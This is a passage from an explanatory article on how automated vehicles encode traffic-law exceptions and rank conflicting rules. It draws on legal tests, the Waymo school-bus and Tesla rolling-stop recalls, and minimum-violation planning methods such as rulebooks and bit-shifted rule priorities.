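With the second version, engineers can justify a planner feature, such as choosing the fastest lane in a jam, by citing a rule that already includes its exceptions. But the method covers only exceptions that someone has written down. Prakken notes that such software cannot recognise when a situation calls for a new exception.

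### Breaking a rule to avoid a crash

Suppose a child runs into the road from between parked cars and the vehicle cannot stop in time. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the vehicle's lane.

Britain's traffic sign regulations allow a driver to cross a solid white line in the middle of the road if it is safe to do so and necessary to avoid an accident. An engineer can encode this exception as part of the rule.

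Dutch law reaches the same result through a general clause. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic. Because the Act ranks above the regulations, Prakken treats Article 5 as an implicit exception to every specific rule in them. If staying behind the line would endanger the child, the driver may cross it. The clause is harder to encode because "danger" is open-textured, and Prakken doubts that rule-based software could apply such a broad clause.

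Where no exception applies, a driver may be able to rely on necessity. Prakken gives the example of driving safely through a red light to get an injured passenger to hospital, which Dutch law allows if it is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Germany's act on regulatory offences similarly requires that there is a present danger to life, health, property or another legal interest, that there is no other way to avert it, and that the protected interest substantially outweighs the one the driver harms.

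English courts have been less generous. In *R v Willer* (1986), the Court of Appeal quashed the reckless driving conviction of a driver who had mounted the pavement to escape a gang, but the defence that grew out of this case requires a threat of death or serious injury. In *Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), Lord Denning imagined a fire-engine driver who goes through a red light on a clear road to save a man from a burning house. He concluded that the driver would commit an offence but should be congratulated rather than prosecuted. Such a driver would have depended on police discretion. Fire engines now have a written exemption, but an ordinary driver with an injured passenger does not.

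Courts apply these tests afterwards, while a planner has to decide in a fraction of a second. The tests are still useful because software can check part of them. If reachability analysis finds no lawful trajectory that avoids the child, there is, under the system's assumptions, no other way to avert the danger. Weighing the two harms is harder because it depends on how certain the ADS is that the object is a child and that the oncoming lane is empty.

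Necessity is also a weak defence if the vehicle was already driving too fast. Dutch drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. According to Prakken, Dutch courts put most weight on how much care the driver took to avoid a dangerous situation, and they hardly ever see a true dilemma. The closest case he found concerned a driver who swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and hit another car. The Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to accept a real risk of serious injury to himself. This gives engineers a reason to make the vehicle slow down beside parked cars, so that it seldom has to choose between hitting the child and crossing the line.

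### A lane blocked by a broken-down vehicle

A car is behind a broken-down vehicle in a lane between a solid line and a pavement. A person would check for oncoming traffic and drive round the vehicle, but software that simply obeys the line will wait. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) uses this case and a similar one, in which a car has stalled just before a roundabout. The French traffic code lets vehicles leave the roadway only in an "absolute emergency", and a stalled car would hardly count as one.

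A driver can seldom plead necessity here, because a delay alone endangers nobody. The driver therefore needs a written legal exception, and the law on this differs from place to place.

| Place | Basic rule | When a driver may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | do not cross a solid centre line | to pass a stationary vehicle, if safe and necessary |
| Texas | keep to the right half of the road | to get round an obstruction, while yielding to oncoming vehicles that are an immediate hazard |
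| Australia | keep to the left of the dividing line | to avoid an obstruction, with a clear view ahead, if necessary, reasonable and safe |
| France | stay on the roadway | only in an absolute emergency |

Even a clear exception can be hard to apply. The Australian rules do not count a vehicle as an obstruction merely because it has stopped in traffic or is moving slowly. The ADS must therefore tell a breakdown from a queue, perhaps by the hazard lights, an open bonnet or the time since the vehicle last moved. If it mistakes a queue for a breakdown, it will drive past the waiting cars on the wrong side of the road.

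Dutch law is less certain. Prakken lists passing a stationary vehicle where lane changes are forbidden as an act that is illegal but socially acceptable. But the manoeuvre may be lawful under his own reading of Article 5, because the article also forbids impeding traffic, and a vehicle that waits behind the obstacle for an hour impedes it.

The 2012 paper proposes letting the vehicle reason about when to relax a rule, so that it does not get stuck. Prakken points out that the system's behaviour rules can refer to a manoeuvre being illegal, but the system has no rules for determining whether it is. The system therefore cannot distinguish a breach from a permitted exception, and an engineer needs that distinction before deciding what the vehicle may do.

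Driving too cautiously can also break the law. California police stopped one of Google's self-driving cars that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph on such roads for safety. The police considered that the car had breached the state's ban on driving so slowly that it impedes the normal movement of traffic, and Prakken thinks it would also have breached Article 5 in the Netherlands.

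### Speed limits that most drivers exceed

If most traffic on a road with a 50 mph limit is moving at 56 mph, other vehicles will come up close behind an automated vehicle travelling at 50 and then overtake it. The speed limit has no exception for keeping up with traffic, so a driver who does so avoids a penalty only if the police choose not to enforce the limit.

Human drivers make that calculation all the time. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren* (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2015) describes drivers as choosing a speed that balances a quick journey against the likelihood and cost of a ticket. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) attributes the great deal of discretion police gained to the complexity of the rules, which could make almost every driver an offender. Police guidance in England and Wales, for example, generally suggests taking action only when a driver exceeds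 the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Another act that Prakken considers illegal but acceptable is driving a few miles per hour over the limit when the whole line of cars is doing so. A planner could easily be programmed to do the same, as in the encoding that allows 5% above the limit. The usual argument for this is safety, because a slow vehicle in fast traffic encourages other drivers to tailgate and overtake.

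But an officer judges one driver on one road after the event, while a programmed margin above the speed limit is company policy for every vehicle on every road. Police also allow a margin partly because speedometers and speed cameras are imprecise, and that doesn't justify faster driving by a vehicle that measures its speed accurately. The vehicle can lawfully address much of the safety problem by keeping to the slow lane and leaving a larger gap ahead so that it never has to brake hard.

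### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus). Texas law also requires them to stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on while children were getting on or off.

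NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, attributes this to a conflict between two aims in the software. The ADS was supposed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The second aim is sensible when a taxi is standing where a bus needs to go, but the two can require opposite actions when a school bus has stopped to let children off.

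The law clearly gives priority to the duty to remain stopped. That duty is specific to this situation, and the Texas rule has no exception for a driver who thinks the bus driver wants to pass.

Waymo's software had contained the priority-vehicle feature for some time before vehicles began moving off while waiting for school buses. This began after the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. The ADS then sometimes calculated that a waiting vehicle was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way. The planner already contained the wrong priority, but it did not cause this behaviour until the prediction stage changed.

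An incident in Atlanta on 22 September led NHTSA to investigate. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already occurred.

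| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | software release with the new prediction method, in broad use from mid-September |
| 22 September | first event that Waymo links to the defect; the car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September to 14 November | 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to correct the software outside its normal release schedule |
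| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the regulator of a defect and its remedy. This recall took no vehicle off the road, because Waymo owned the whole fleet and had finished updating the software three weeks before it filed the report. After the update, the ADS no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also improved its behaviour around school buses in other ways. Waymo reported no collisions linked to the defect.

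Changing the priority was a better remedy than only correcting the predictions, because any prediction method will sometimes wrongly predict that the taxi is in the way. If the duty to remain stopped always comes first, such a mistake no longer matters.

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA also asked Waymo under what circumstances its vehicles may pass a stopped school bus, what criteria the ADS or its remote staff use to decide this, and whether Waymo believes its approach is lawful (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). Every manufacturer should be able to answer such questions about each rule in its software before its vehicles enter service.

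### What happened after the recall

Waymo said in early December that the updates had meaningfully improved its vehicles' performance (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had already disputed this. In a letter of 20 November, its lawyers counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Five happened after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

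Those five passes are weak evidence that the remedy failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later incidents are stronger evidence. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo refused to suspend its service at school times. In December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo used them to test two of its cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total had reached 24.

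At least one of them had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The taxi then sent a query to remote assistance, the staff who advise the vehicles from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

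In this case, the ADS could have ranked its priorities correctly and still broken the law, because it acted on a false answer about the scene. Waymo's remedy changed what the vehicle does when it has the signals recorded as active, so it could not help when the vehicle had received an answer that they were inactive.

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations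 since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the NTSB is investigating a pass by a Waymo vehicle in Austin on 25 March.

Early in 2026, Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had failed to fully address the issue. This is right for the vehicle's behaviour as a whole, but it is still unknown whether the specific change of priority failed. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the violations in Austin alone. Its engineers found the defect while analysing an increase in such events, and the reference to an increase suggests that some vehicles had passed buses earlier, for other reasons.

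Human drivers break this rule often. Cameras on Austin's 519 school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 can't be compared directly with that total, because its vehicles make up a small share of the city's traffic. A fair comparison would need the number of times they met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested in December. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses and still decided to recall the software.

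### May an automated vehicle break a rule on purpose?

Nobody defends the school bus defect, which was a mistake, but engineers and lawyers disagree about whether an automated vehicle should ever break a traffic rule deliberately. Some want it to obey the law to the letter, while others want it to drive as a careful and competent person would, which sometimes means breaking a rule.

The main argument for strict obedience is that legislatures, not manufacturers, should decide the exceptions to traffic rules. A legislature debates exceptions in public and applies them to everyone. If a manufacturer adds its own, it changes the rules of the road without consulting anyone, and thousands of vehicles follow the change from the next software update. Strict obedience is also easier to check, because a regulator can compare the vehicle's behaviour with a published text.

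Germany comes closest to this position. Under section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must bring itself to a safe state. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person who monitors it remotely and can approve the proposal. For example, a vehicle behind a broken-down lorry would stop and propose a way past it.

There is no time to ask a supervisor when a child runs into the road. The German act deals with this by separately requiring an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. A person can also make the wrong decision, as Waymo's agent in Michigan did. That risk is a good reason to show the supervisor clear images and to keep the vehicle's own checks running after an approval, but it does not make the manufacturer's engineers better placed to decide in advance.

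Prakken argues that traffic law should guide an automated vehicle's behaviour without completely governing it, because the vehicle's purpose is to get from one place to another, and social conventions or common sense sometimes outweigh a rule. But Dutch law, by his own account, leaves little room for this. A driver's liability depends very largely on whether the driver broke a rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed. Courts seldom accept a plea of exceptional circumstances. He also finds that good ethical reasons for breaking a traffic rule will often fall under a general legal exception.

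The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Once an engineer has encoded the exceptions as well as the rules, swerving to save the child is usually lawful, and neither side would object to it. They still disagree about breaking a rule to save time or to match what other drivers do, but the case for breaking it is weakest in those situations.

Britain examined exactly such cases. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advise on law reform, reviewed the law on automated vehicles between 2018 and 2022. They consulted on three kinds of behaviour:

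- **Mounting the pavement.** The *Highway Code* forbids driving on the pavement but makes an exception for emergencies. A vehicle programmed never to do it would be stricter than the law and might block an ambulance.
- **Exceeding the speed limit within accepted tolerances.** No exception allows this, so a vehicle that did it would be relying on police practice.
- **Edging through pedestrians.** A vehicle that always waits for a clear gap may never get out of a crowded street. If it creeps forward, a pedestrian who doesn't step aside could be hurt.

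The third is the hardest, because no numerical rule resolves it. A human driver creeps forward while watching faces and can tell who has noticed the car. An ADS that cannot do this reliably should wait longer than a person would, even if both have the same legal duty of care.

The Commissions also consulted on a digital highway code, which would give developers more precise rules. This would answer part of the complaint that strict obedience to vague rules is impossible. But the code could not list every exception, and Reed (2021) sees the complexity of driving environments as an obstacle to relying on digital rules.

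The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart separately offered three options for how safe automated vehicles should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average human driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the third standard is less demanding than it sounds. Some respondents thought all three standards were too low, and some insisted that any standard must be measurable.

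Parliament chose a version of the first option. The government must write a statement of safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Britain already defines careless driving in nearly the same words, as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The standard therefore describes how people ought to drive, so a manufacturer cannot meet it by showing that its vehicles speed no more than human drivers do.

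The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires an automated vehicle to travel "legally" as well as safely. The Act allows an "acceptably low" risk of infractions, which can fairly be read as tolerating rare errors. But it is hard to see how a regulator could call the risk low for software designed to match the speed of surrounding traffic, since it would commit an infraction whenever that traffic was too fast. A swerve that falls within a written exception would not be an infraction, because a human driver who did the same would commit no offence.

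No real dispute has yet been decided under these tests. The definition of travelling legally did not come into force when the Act was passed, and the government has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

Australia's National Transport Commission, which advises the country's governments on transport law, has proposed requiring companies to show how their ADS will comply with road traffic laws. Its 2022 framework adds a general duty to keep the ADS safe so far as is reasonably practicable. The two duties do not conflict when a vehicle is stuck behind an obstruction in a dangerous place, because the Australian road rules already let a driver go round it. A manufacturer loses less by obeying the law strictly when written exceptions like this one are more complete.

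### Tesla's rolling stops

American regulators have dealt with one clear case of software designed to relax a traffic rule. In October 2020, Tesla began to give selected customers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that could roll through some stop signs. This was a driver-assistance system, so the person at the wheel remained responsible, but the software set the speed.

Tesla had limited the feature carefully. The driver had to switch it on, and the car had to approach an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at no more than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility had to be sufficient, and the car had to detect no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If all these conditions were met, the car could continue at up to 5.6 mph.

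Many human drivers do the same, including some of those in the German stop-sign recordings. NHTSA nevertheless raised the matter with Tesla in two meetings in January 2022. Tesla then recalled all 53,822 cars with the software and disabled the feature because, according to the recall report, failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

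Musk's objection has some merit, because rolling slowly through an empty junction endangers nobody. But the feature relied on the car correctly detecting that the junction was empty. A full stop gives the sensors more time to detect a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, and it is what the cyclist expects the car to do. Tesla's cars also had a person at the wheel as a second safeguard, which a driverless taxi lacks.

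No court ruled on the feature, so the recall is not a binding precedent. It is also of little help with the broken-down lorry, where obeying the line could hold up a vehicle for hours. A full stop at a junction takes a few seconds, and NHTSA would not accept that delay as a reason to ignore an unambiguous rule. A manufacturer that considers the rule pointless at an empty junction can ask legislators to change it. Idaho changed its rule for cyclists in 1982, and they may treat a stop sign as a give-way sign.

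## Ranking the rules so that the planner can choose which to break

Encoding the law's written exceptions removes many apparent conflicts between rules, but some remain. A van may break down beside a solid line that the law lets nobody cross, or another road user may behave so badly that no lawful trajectory is left. A minimum-violation planner then chooses the trajectory that breaks the rules least.

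To find that trajectory, the planner needs a score for how badly each option breaks each rule and a way to compare options that break different rules. The scores can largely be measured, but the comparison requires a judgement about which rules matter more, and whoever makes that judgement decides which laws the vehicle will break.

### One blocked lane and a weighted sum

Suppose a van has broken down in a lane bordered by a solid line. The oncoming lane is clear, and the planner has found three collision-free trajectories.

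| Option | Too close to the van by | Time over the line | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait behind the van | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |
| B: cross the line and pass | 0 m | 6 s | 8 s |
| C: squeeze past within the lane | 0.8 m | 0 s | 5 s |

Option C is the most dangerous, because somebody may be about to step out of the van.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 50 per metre of missing clearance, 10 per second over the line and 1 per second lost, the costs are:

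A: 60
B: 6 × 10 + 8 = 68
C: 0.8 × 50 + 5 = 45

The planner therefore chooses C, the unsafe option. Together, the three weights make 0.8 m of clearance worth less than a minute, although no engineer decided this and each weight may have looked reasonable on its own.

Better weights can fix this scene. At 80 per metre, C's penalty is 69, so the vehicle waits if it expects a delay of less than 68 seconds and otherwise crosses the line, as a sensible driver might. But passing a long lorry takes more time over the line, which raises B's penalty, so the vehicle could again choose to squeeze past.

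Delay has no upper limit, so a long enough delay outweighs any fixed weight on safety. If the lane were blocked for an hour, the vehicle would wait instead of squeezing past only if the clearance weight were about 4,500 per metre. With that weight, it would also wait seven minutes to avoid passing 10 cm too close.

### The most important rule first

A lexicographic order avoids such trades. The engineer ranks the rules and lists each option's scores in that order. The better option is the one with the lower score at the first place where the lists differ, just as the first differing letter determines the order of two words in a dictionary.

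Ranking clearance first, the line second and delay third gives the lists A = (0, 0, 60), B = (0, 6, 8) and C = (0.8, 0, 5). The planner rules out C on the first score and B on the second, which leaves A, and the vehicle waits. Because the planner never reaches the delay scores, it would still choose A if the lane stayed blocked for an hour and A's list became (0, 0, 3600).

In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) describe a simulated vehicle that stopped behind a parked car because lane keeping ranked above the minimum speed. They moved the parked car slightly away from the middle of the lane so that the vehicle could pass, and they note that a rule about reaching the destination would have made this unnecessary.

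Ranking all delay above the line would make the vehicle cross the line to save a single second behind a bus that is about to pull away. It works better to rank only delay beyond a threshold above the line. Suppose the order is clearance, delay beyond 20 seconds, the line, and then total delay. The lists become A = (0, 40, 0, 60), B = (0, 0, 6, 8) and C = (0.8, 0, 0, 5). C loses on clearance, and B beats A on delay beyond 20 seconds. If the expected wait were only 15 seconds, A would be (0, 0, 0, 15) and the vehicle would wait.

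This order gives a sensible result, but somebody has to choose the threshold, because traffic law does not specify one. A planner that looks eight seconds ahead cannot predict a one-minute wait, so in practice the rule would probably count how long the vehicle has already been standing there. The count must exclude waiting that the law requires, or a vehicle queuing at a red light would cross the line after 20 seconds to overtake the queue. Waymo's school bus recall came from a similar mistake, in which clearing the way for a bus took priority over staying stopped for it.

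Where the law lets a driver cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle, the engineer doesn't need the threshold. Writing the exception into the line rule lowers B's line score to zero, so B's list becomes (0, 0, 8) and the original order selects it. The threshold changes the outcome only where the law has no such exception, and there it makes the vehicle break the law to save time.

### Rulebooks leave some pairs unranked

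A lexicographic order requires the engineer to rank every pair of rules, even pairs on which nobody has a settled view. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a looser structure in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv.

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. The rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order, in which one rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or they may not be comparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. If the rules form a single ranked list, this gives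 the lexicographic order.

For the blocked lane, a rulebook could put clearance at the top and total delay at the bottom. Not crossing the line and avoiding delay beyond 20 seconds would sit between them, with neither ranked above the other. The rulebook would exclude C, the dangerous option, because A and B both do better on clearance, which outranks everything else. But A does better on the line and B on the long delay, so the rulebook would leave open whether to wait (A) or cross (B).

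The planner still has to do one or the other, so developers refine the rulebook until no open choices remain. Censi and colleagues allow three operations: ranking a pair that was unranked, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these reverses a preference already in the rulebook. A company could therefore refine an international rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore and keep every strict preference in the original.

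Adding together the penalties for rules of equal rank can reintroduce weights. In one test, which involved a lane change close to a junction, the penalty for changing lanes late was added to a penalty for turning sharply. The weight on the sharp-turn penalty changed the planner's chosen path. Weights do less harm within a single rank than across ranks, because the sum can never outweigh a higher-ranked rule.

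They also tried a version of the blocked lane on the planner of their test car, a Renault Zoe. Getting past the obstacle ranked highest, followed by clearance and lane keeping, which they tried in both orders. With clearance second, the car's path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room, like option B. With the order reversed, it stayed in the lane and passed too close, like option C. This was a simplified example, and ranking getting past the obstacle first would be risky on a real road. If oncoming traffic ruled out option B, the car would squeeze past rather than wait, even with clearance ranked second.

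How each rule's violations are scored matters as much as the rule's rank. A speed rule that gives 0 below the limit and 1 above it treats 46 km/h in a 45 zone the same as 90. If the vehicle has to exceed the limit for a more important reason, the rule gives it no incentive to exceed it by less. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. More generally, they advise defining each rule with its violation in mind.

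The ranking can also determine which vehicle the car hits. In another test, the planner was given input indicating that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 m to stop. With a single rule against all collisions, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

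The second order protects the company from blame but results in a faster impact. If that impact is more likely to injure someone, the order seems hard to reconcile with the German requirement that accident-avoidance systems put human life first.

### Groups of rules with equal rank

In 2019, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, too many to rank one at a time. Censi and colleagues therefore suggested sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to compare.

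Xiao and colleagues use this structure and require any two rules to be either ranked or equal in rank. Their method compares two trajectories by finding the most important group of rules that each one breaks. The trajectory whose group is less important ranks higher. If both break the same group, the one with the smaller worst score in that group ranks higher, and if those scores are equal, the comparison moves down the ranking.

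Giving several rules equal rank shortens the ranking, but their scores must then be on a common scale. In one example, lane keeping and the speed limit have equal rank, so a trajectory whose worst score in that group is 0.1 beats one whose worst score is 0.4. Setting that scale means choosing weights again, though only within the group.

To find the best trajectory, the planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes some groups and tries again. The sequence for three groups appears in an earlier version of the work, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021):

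1. relax nothing
2. relax the lowest group
3. relax the middle group
4. relax the lowest and middle groups
5. relax the highest group
6. relax the highest and lowest groups
7. relax the highest and middle groups
8. relax everything

The planner tries giving up the middle group alone before giving up the middle and lowest together, so it doesn't give up the lowest group unless that helps. The sequence follows binary counting from 000 to 111, with the most important group as the first digit. It doubles in length with each extra group, so a dozen groups could require 4,096 attempts, each of which means planning the whole manoeuvre again.

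In one simulated scene, the vehicle had to pass between a parked car and a moving one, with a pedestrian nearby. The required clearance grew with speed, so the vehicle could not satisfy both the clearance and minimum-speed rules. Given full knowledge of the scene, the method found a trajectory by relaxing only the minimum-speed rule, with a violation score of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same calculation can judge a trajectory from another source. Xiao and colleagues tested one they had drawn by hand for this scene. It broke only the minimum speed rule, with a score of 0.68, but it failed because the method could find a better trajectory. The test is strict enough that it would also fail a driver who scored 0.55, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" for trajectories that fail so narrowly.

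Their version for use while driving covers only the next 20 m and was slow. In a test on a curved road with no other traffic, computing each step took one to two seconds even when the car only had to follow the lane centre, although they expected better software to cut this considerably.

### Packing the ranking into one number

Halder and colleagues published a faster method in April 2026. Their design uses it only after ordinary planning and trajectory repair have both failed. Because the resulting trajectory deliberately breaks a rule, they recommend that a safety operator or an automatic check approve it before the vehicle follows it. Without approval, the vehicle carries out its fail-safe manoeuvre.

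The method starts by measuring each violation in signal temporal logic. Ordinary robustness depends only on the worst moment, so two trajectories that swing equally far out of the lane to pass a broken-down vehicle score the same, even if only one of them returns. Measures based only on duration ignore how far the vehicle strays. In one simulated junction, a planner using such a measure left the road to make way for an ambulance and did not return.

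The new measure therefore combines the size of a violation with its duration. The method still has one weight to tune, but that weight balances the size and duration of the same violation rather than two different rules.

The next step is quantization, which sorts each score into levels. Without it, a strict lexicographic order is too sensitive to small differences. It ranks scores of (3.005, 100) ahead of (3.006, 2), although the first scores are practically equal and the second differ fiftyfold. Once 3.005 and 3.006 are in the same level, the planner compares the scores for the second rule instead. An engineer might also put 0.5 and 1 km/h over the speed limit in the same level, and 10 km/h over several levels higher.

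However, only perfect compliance gets level zero. A trajectory that comes 1 cm too close to a parked van gets level one and ranks below waiting, however long the wait. If the top rule scored the probability of a collision, the vehicle might never set off, because moving is nearly always slightly riskier than standing still. An engineer would have to build a tolerance into the rule itself.

Finally, the method packs the levels into one whole number. The example in the paper is again a broken-down vehicle, with three rules in the order collision, progress and lane. Collision has levels 0 and 1, which need one binary digit. Progress has levels 0 to 6, which need three digits, and the lane has levels 0 to 3, which need two. Written side by side, the digits form a single number:

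| Trajectory | Collision, progress, lane | Binary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes and returns to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| passes but does not return | 0, 1, 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| goes furthest but does not return | 0, 1, 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| collides | 1, 4, 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The technique is called bit-shifting because it moves each level to the left to make room for the less important ones. Here it multiplies the collision level by 32 and the progress level by 4. The result is still a weighted sum, but it cannot fail the way the first one did. Because the levels are capped, progress and lane together can add at most 27, so they never outweigh a collision. In the blocked lane, even an hour's wait would reach only the top delay level, which would count for less than the smallest breach of clearance.

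The planner can now minimize this one number with ordinary software. It draws 1,000 random sequences of steering and braking, scores the resulting trajectories and shifts its search towards the better ones. It repeats this 20 times with fewer and fewer samples, about 11,000 in all, and returns the best trajectory it found.

Halder and colleagues tested the method with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. Planning took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual alternative, which optimizes one rule at a time and fixes each result before moving to the next, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of scenes. Where both methods succeeded, their trajectories were almost equally good. With the packed number, the new search method did at least as well as each of five other solvers in 74 to 93% of scenes.

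In one of these scenes, the vehicle had to turn left at a busy junction. It moved to the right to let an ambulance pass, returned to its lane, and then had to brake hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. This shows that the planner can leave its lane to follow a more important rule and then return.

Several limits remain:

- **Speed.** At 0.38 seconds on a powerful workstation, planning takes nearly four times as long as a cycle of a tenth of a second allows.
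- **Foresight.** Each plan covers only three seconds, in steps of 0.2 seconds, and assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. Option B needs six seconds over the line, so no single plan would show the vehicle returning to its lane.
- **Order inversion.** If two scores fall into the same level, a less important rule can reverse the true order. In tests on small problems, more levels reduced the resulting extra violations.
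- **Tuning.** Engineers still set the range of the levels by hand for each rule.
- **Optimality.** A search with a limited number of samples can miss the best trajectory. On 10,000 small problems with known answers, the cost was on average only 0.26% above the best possible, but traffic scenes are harder.

The method has not yet been used to drive a real vehicle. It also has no way to check whether the ranking it is given is sensible. In the three-rule example, making progress ranks above staying in the lane, so the vehicle passes the broken-down vehicle. In the twelve-rule list, staying in the lane is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last, and the rule against holding up traffic doesn't apply behind a slow vehicle, so the vehicle would presumably wait behind the same breakdown. The list also ranks staying in the lane above giving way at a junction, which few driving instructors would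 accept as a general principle.

### How people rank the rules

One way to check a ranking of the rules is to ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. The Reasonable Crowd dataset contains 92 driving scenes, each with several possible trajectories and human judgements on pairs of them. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, compares these judgements with a rulebook that its developers wrote without using the data. The rulebook's rankings differed from the human judgements on about 20% of pairs.

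Annotators also disagree with each other. The typical annotator agreed with the majority view about 84% of the time, so a rulebook that agrees with it about 80% of the time does nearly as well.

The developers then fitted a separate order to each scene, and agreement rose. They conclude that people's priorities depend on the context. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because an order fitted to one scene should match that scene's judgements at least as well as a common order does. With only a few trajectories per scene, some of the improvement may also be due to chance. A stronger test would be to fit an order to some scenes of one type, such as blocked lanes, and then check how well it matches the judgements for other scenes of that type.

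Crowd judgements also measure what people like, which may not be what the law requires. Drivers who follow too closely might well prefer a trajectory that does the same. Human preferences seem a good guide to the lower end of the ranking, where comfort competes with progress, but they shouldn't decide whether a vehicle may pass close to a pedestrian to save time.

### Who should set the order

The law already supplies part of the ranking through its priority rules and written exceptions, and engineers should encode these before adding their own priorities.

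Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set these after an informed public debate, and would leave the other priorities to each manufacturer. This position is notable because they develop automated vehicles themselves, and it gives up a freedom their company had. Regulators have not yet produced such a ranking. Mehdipour and colleagues offer one only as an illustration, placing clearance from pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit.

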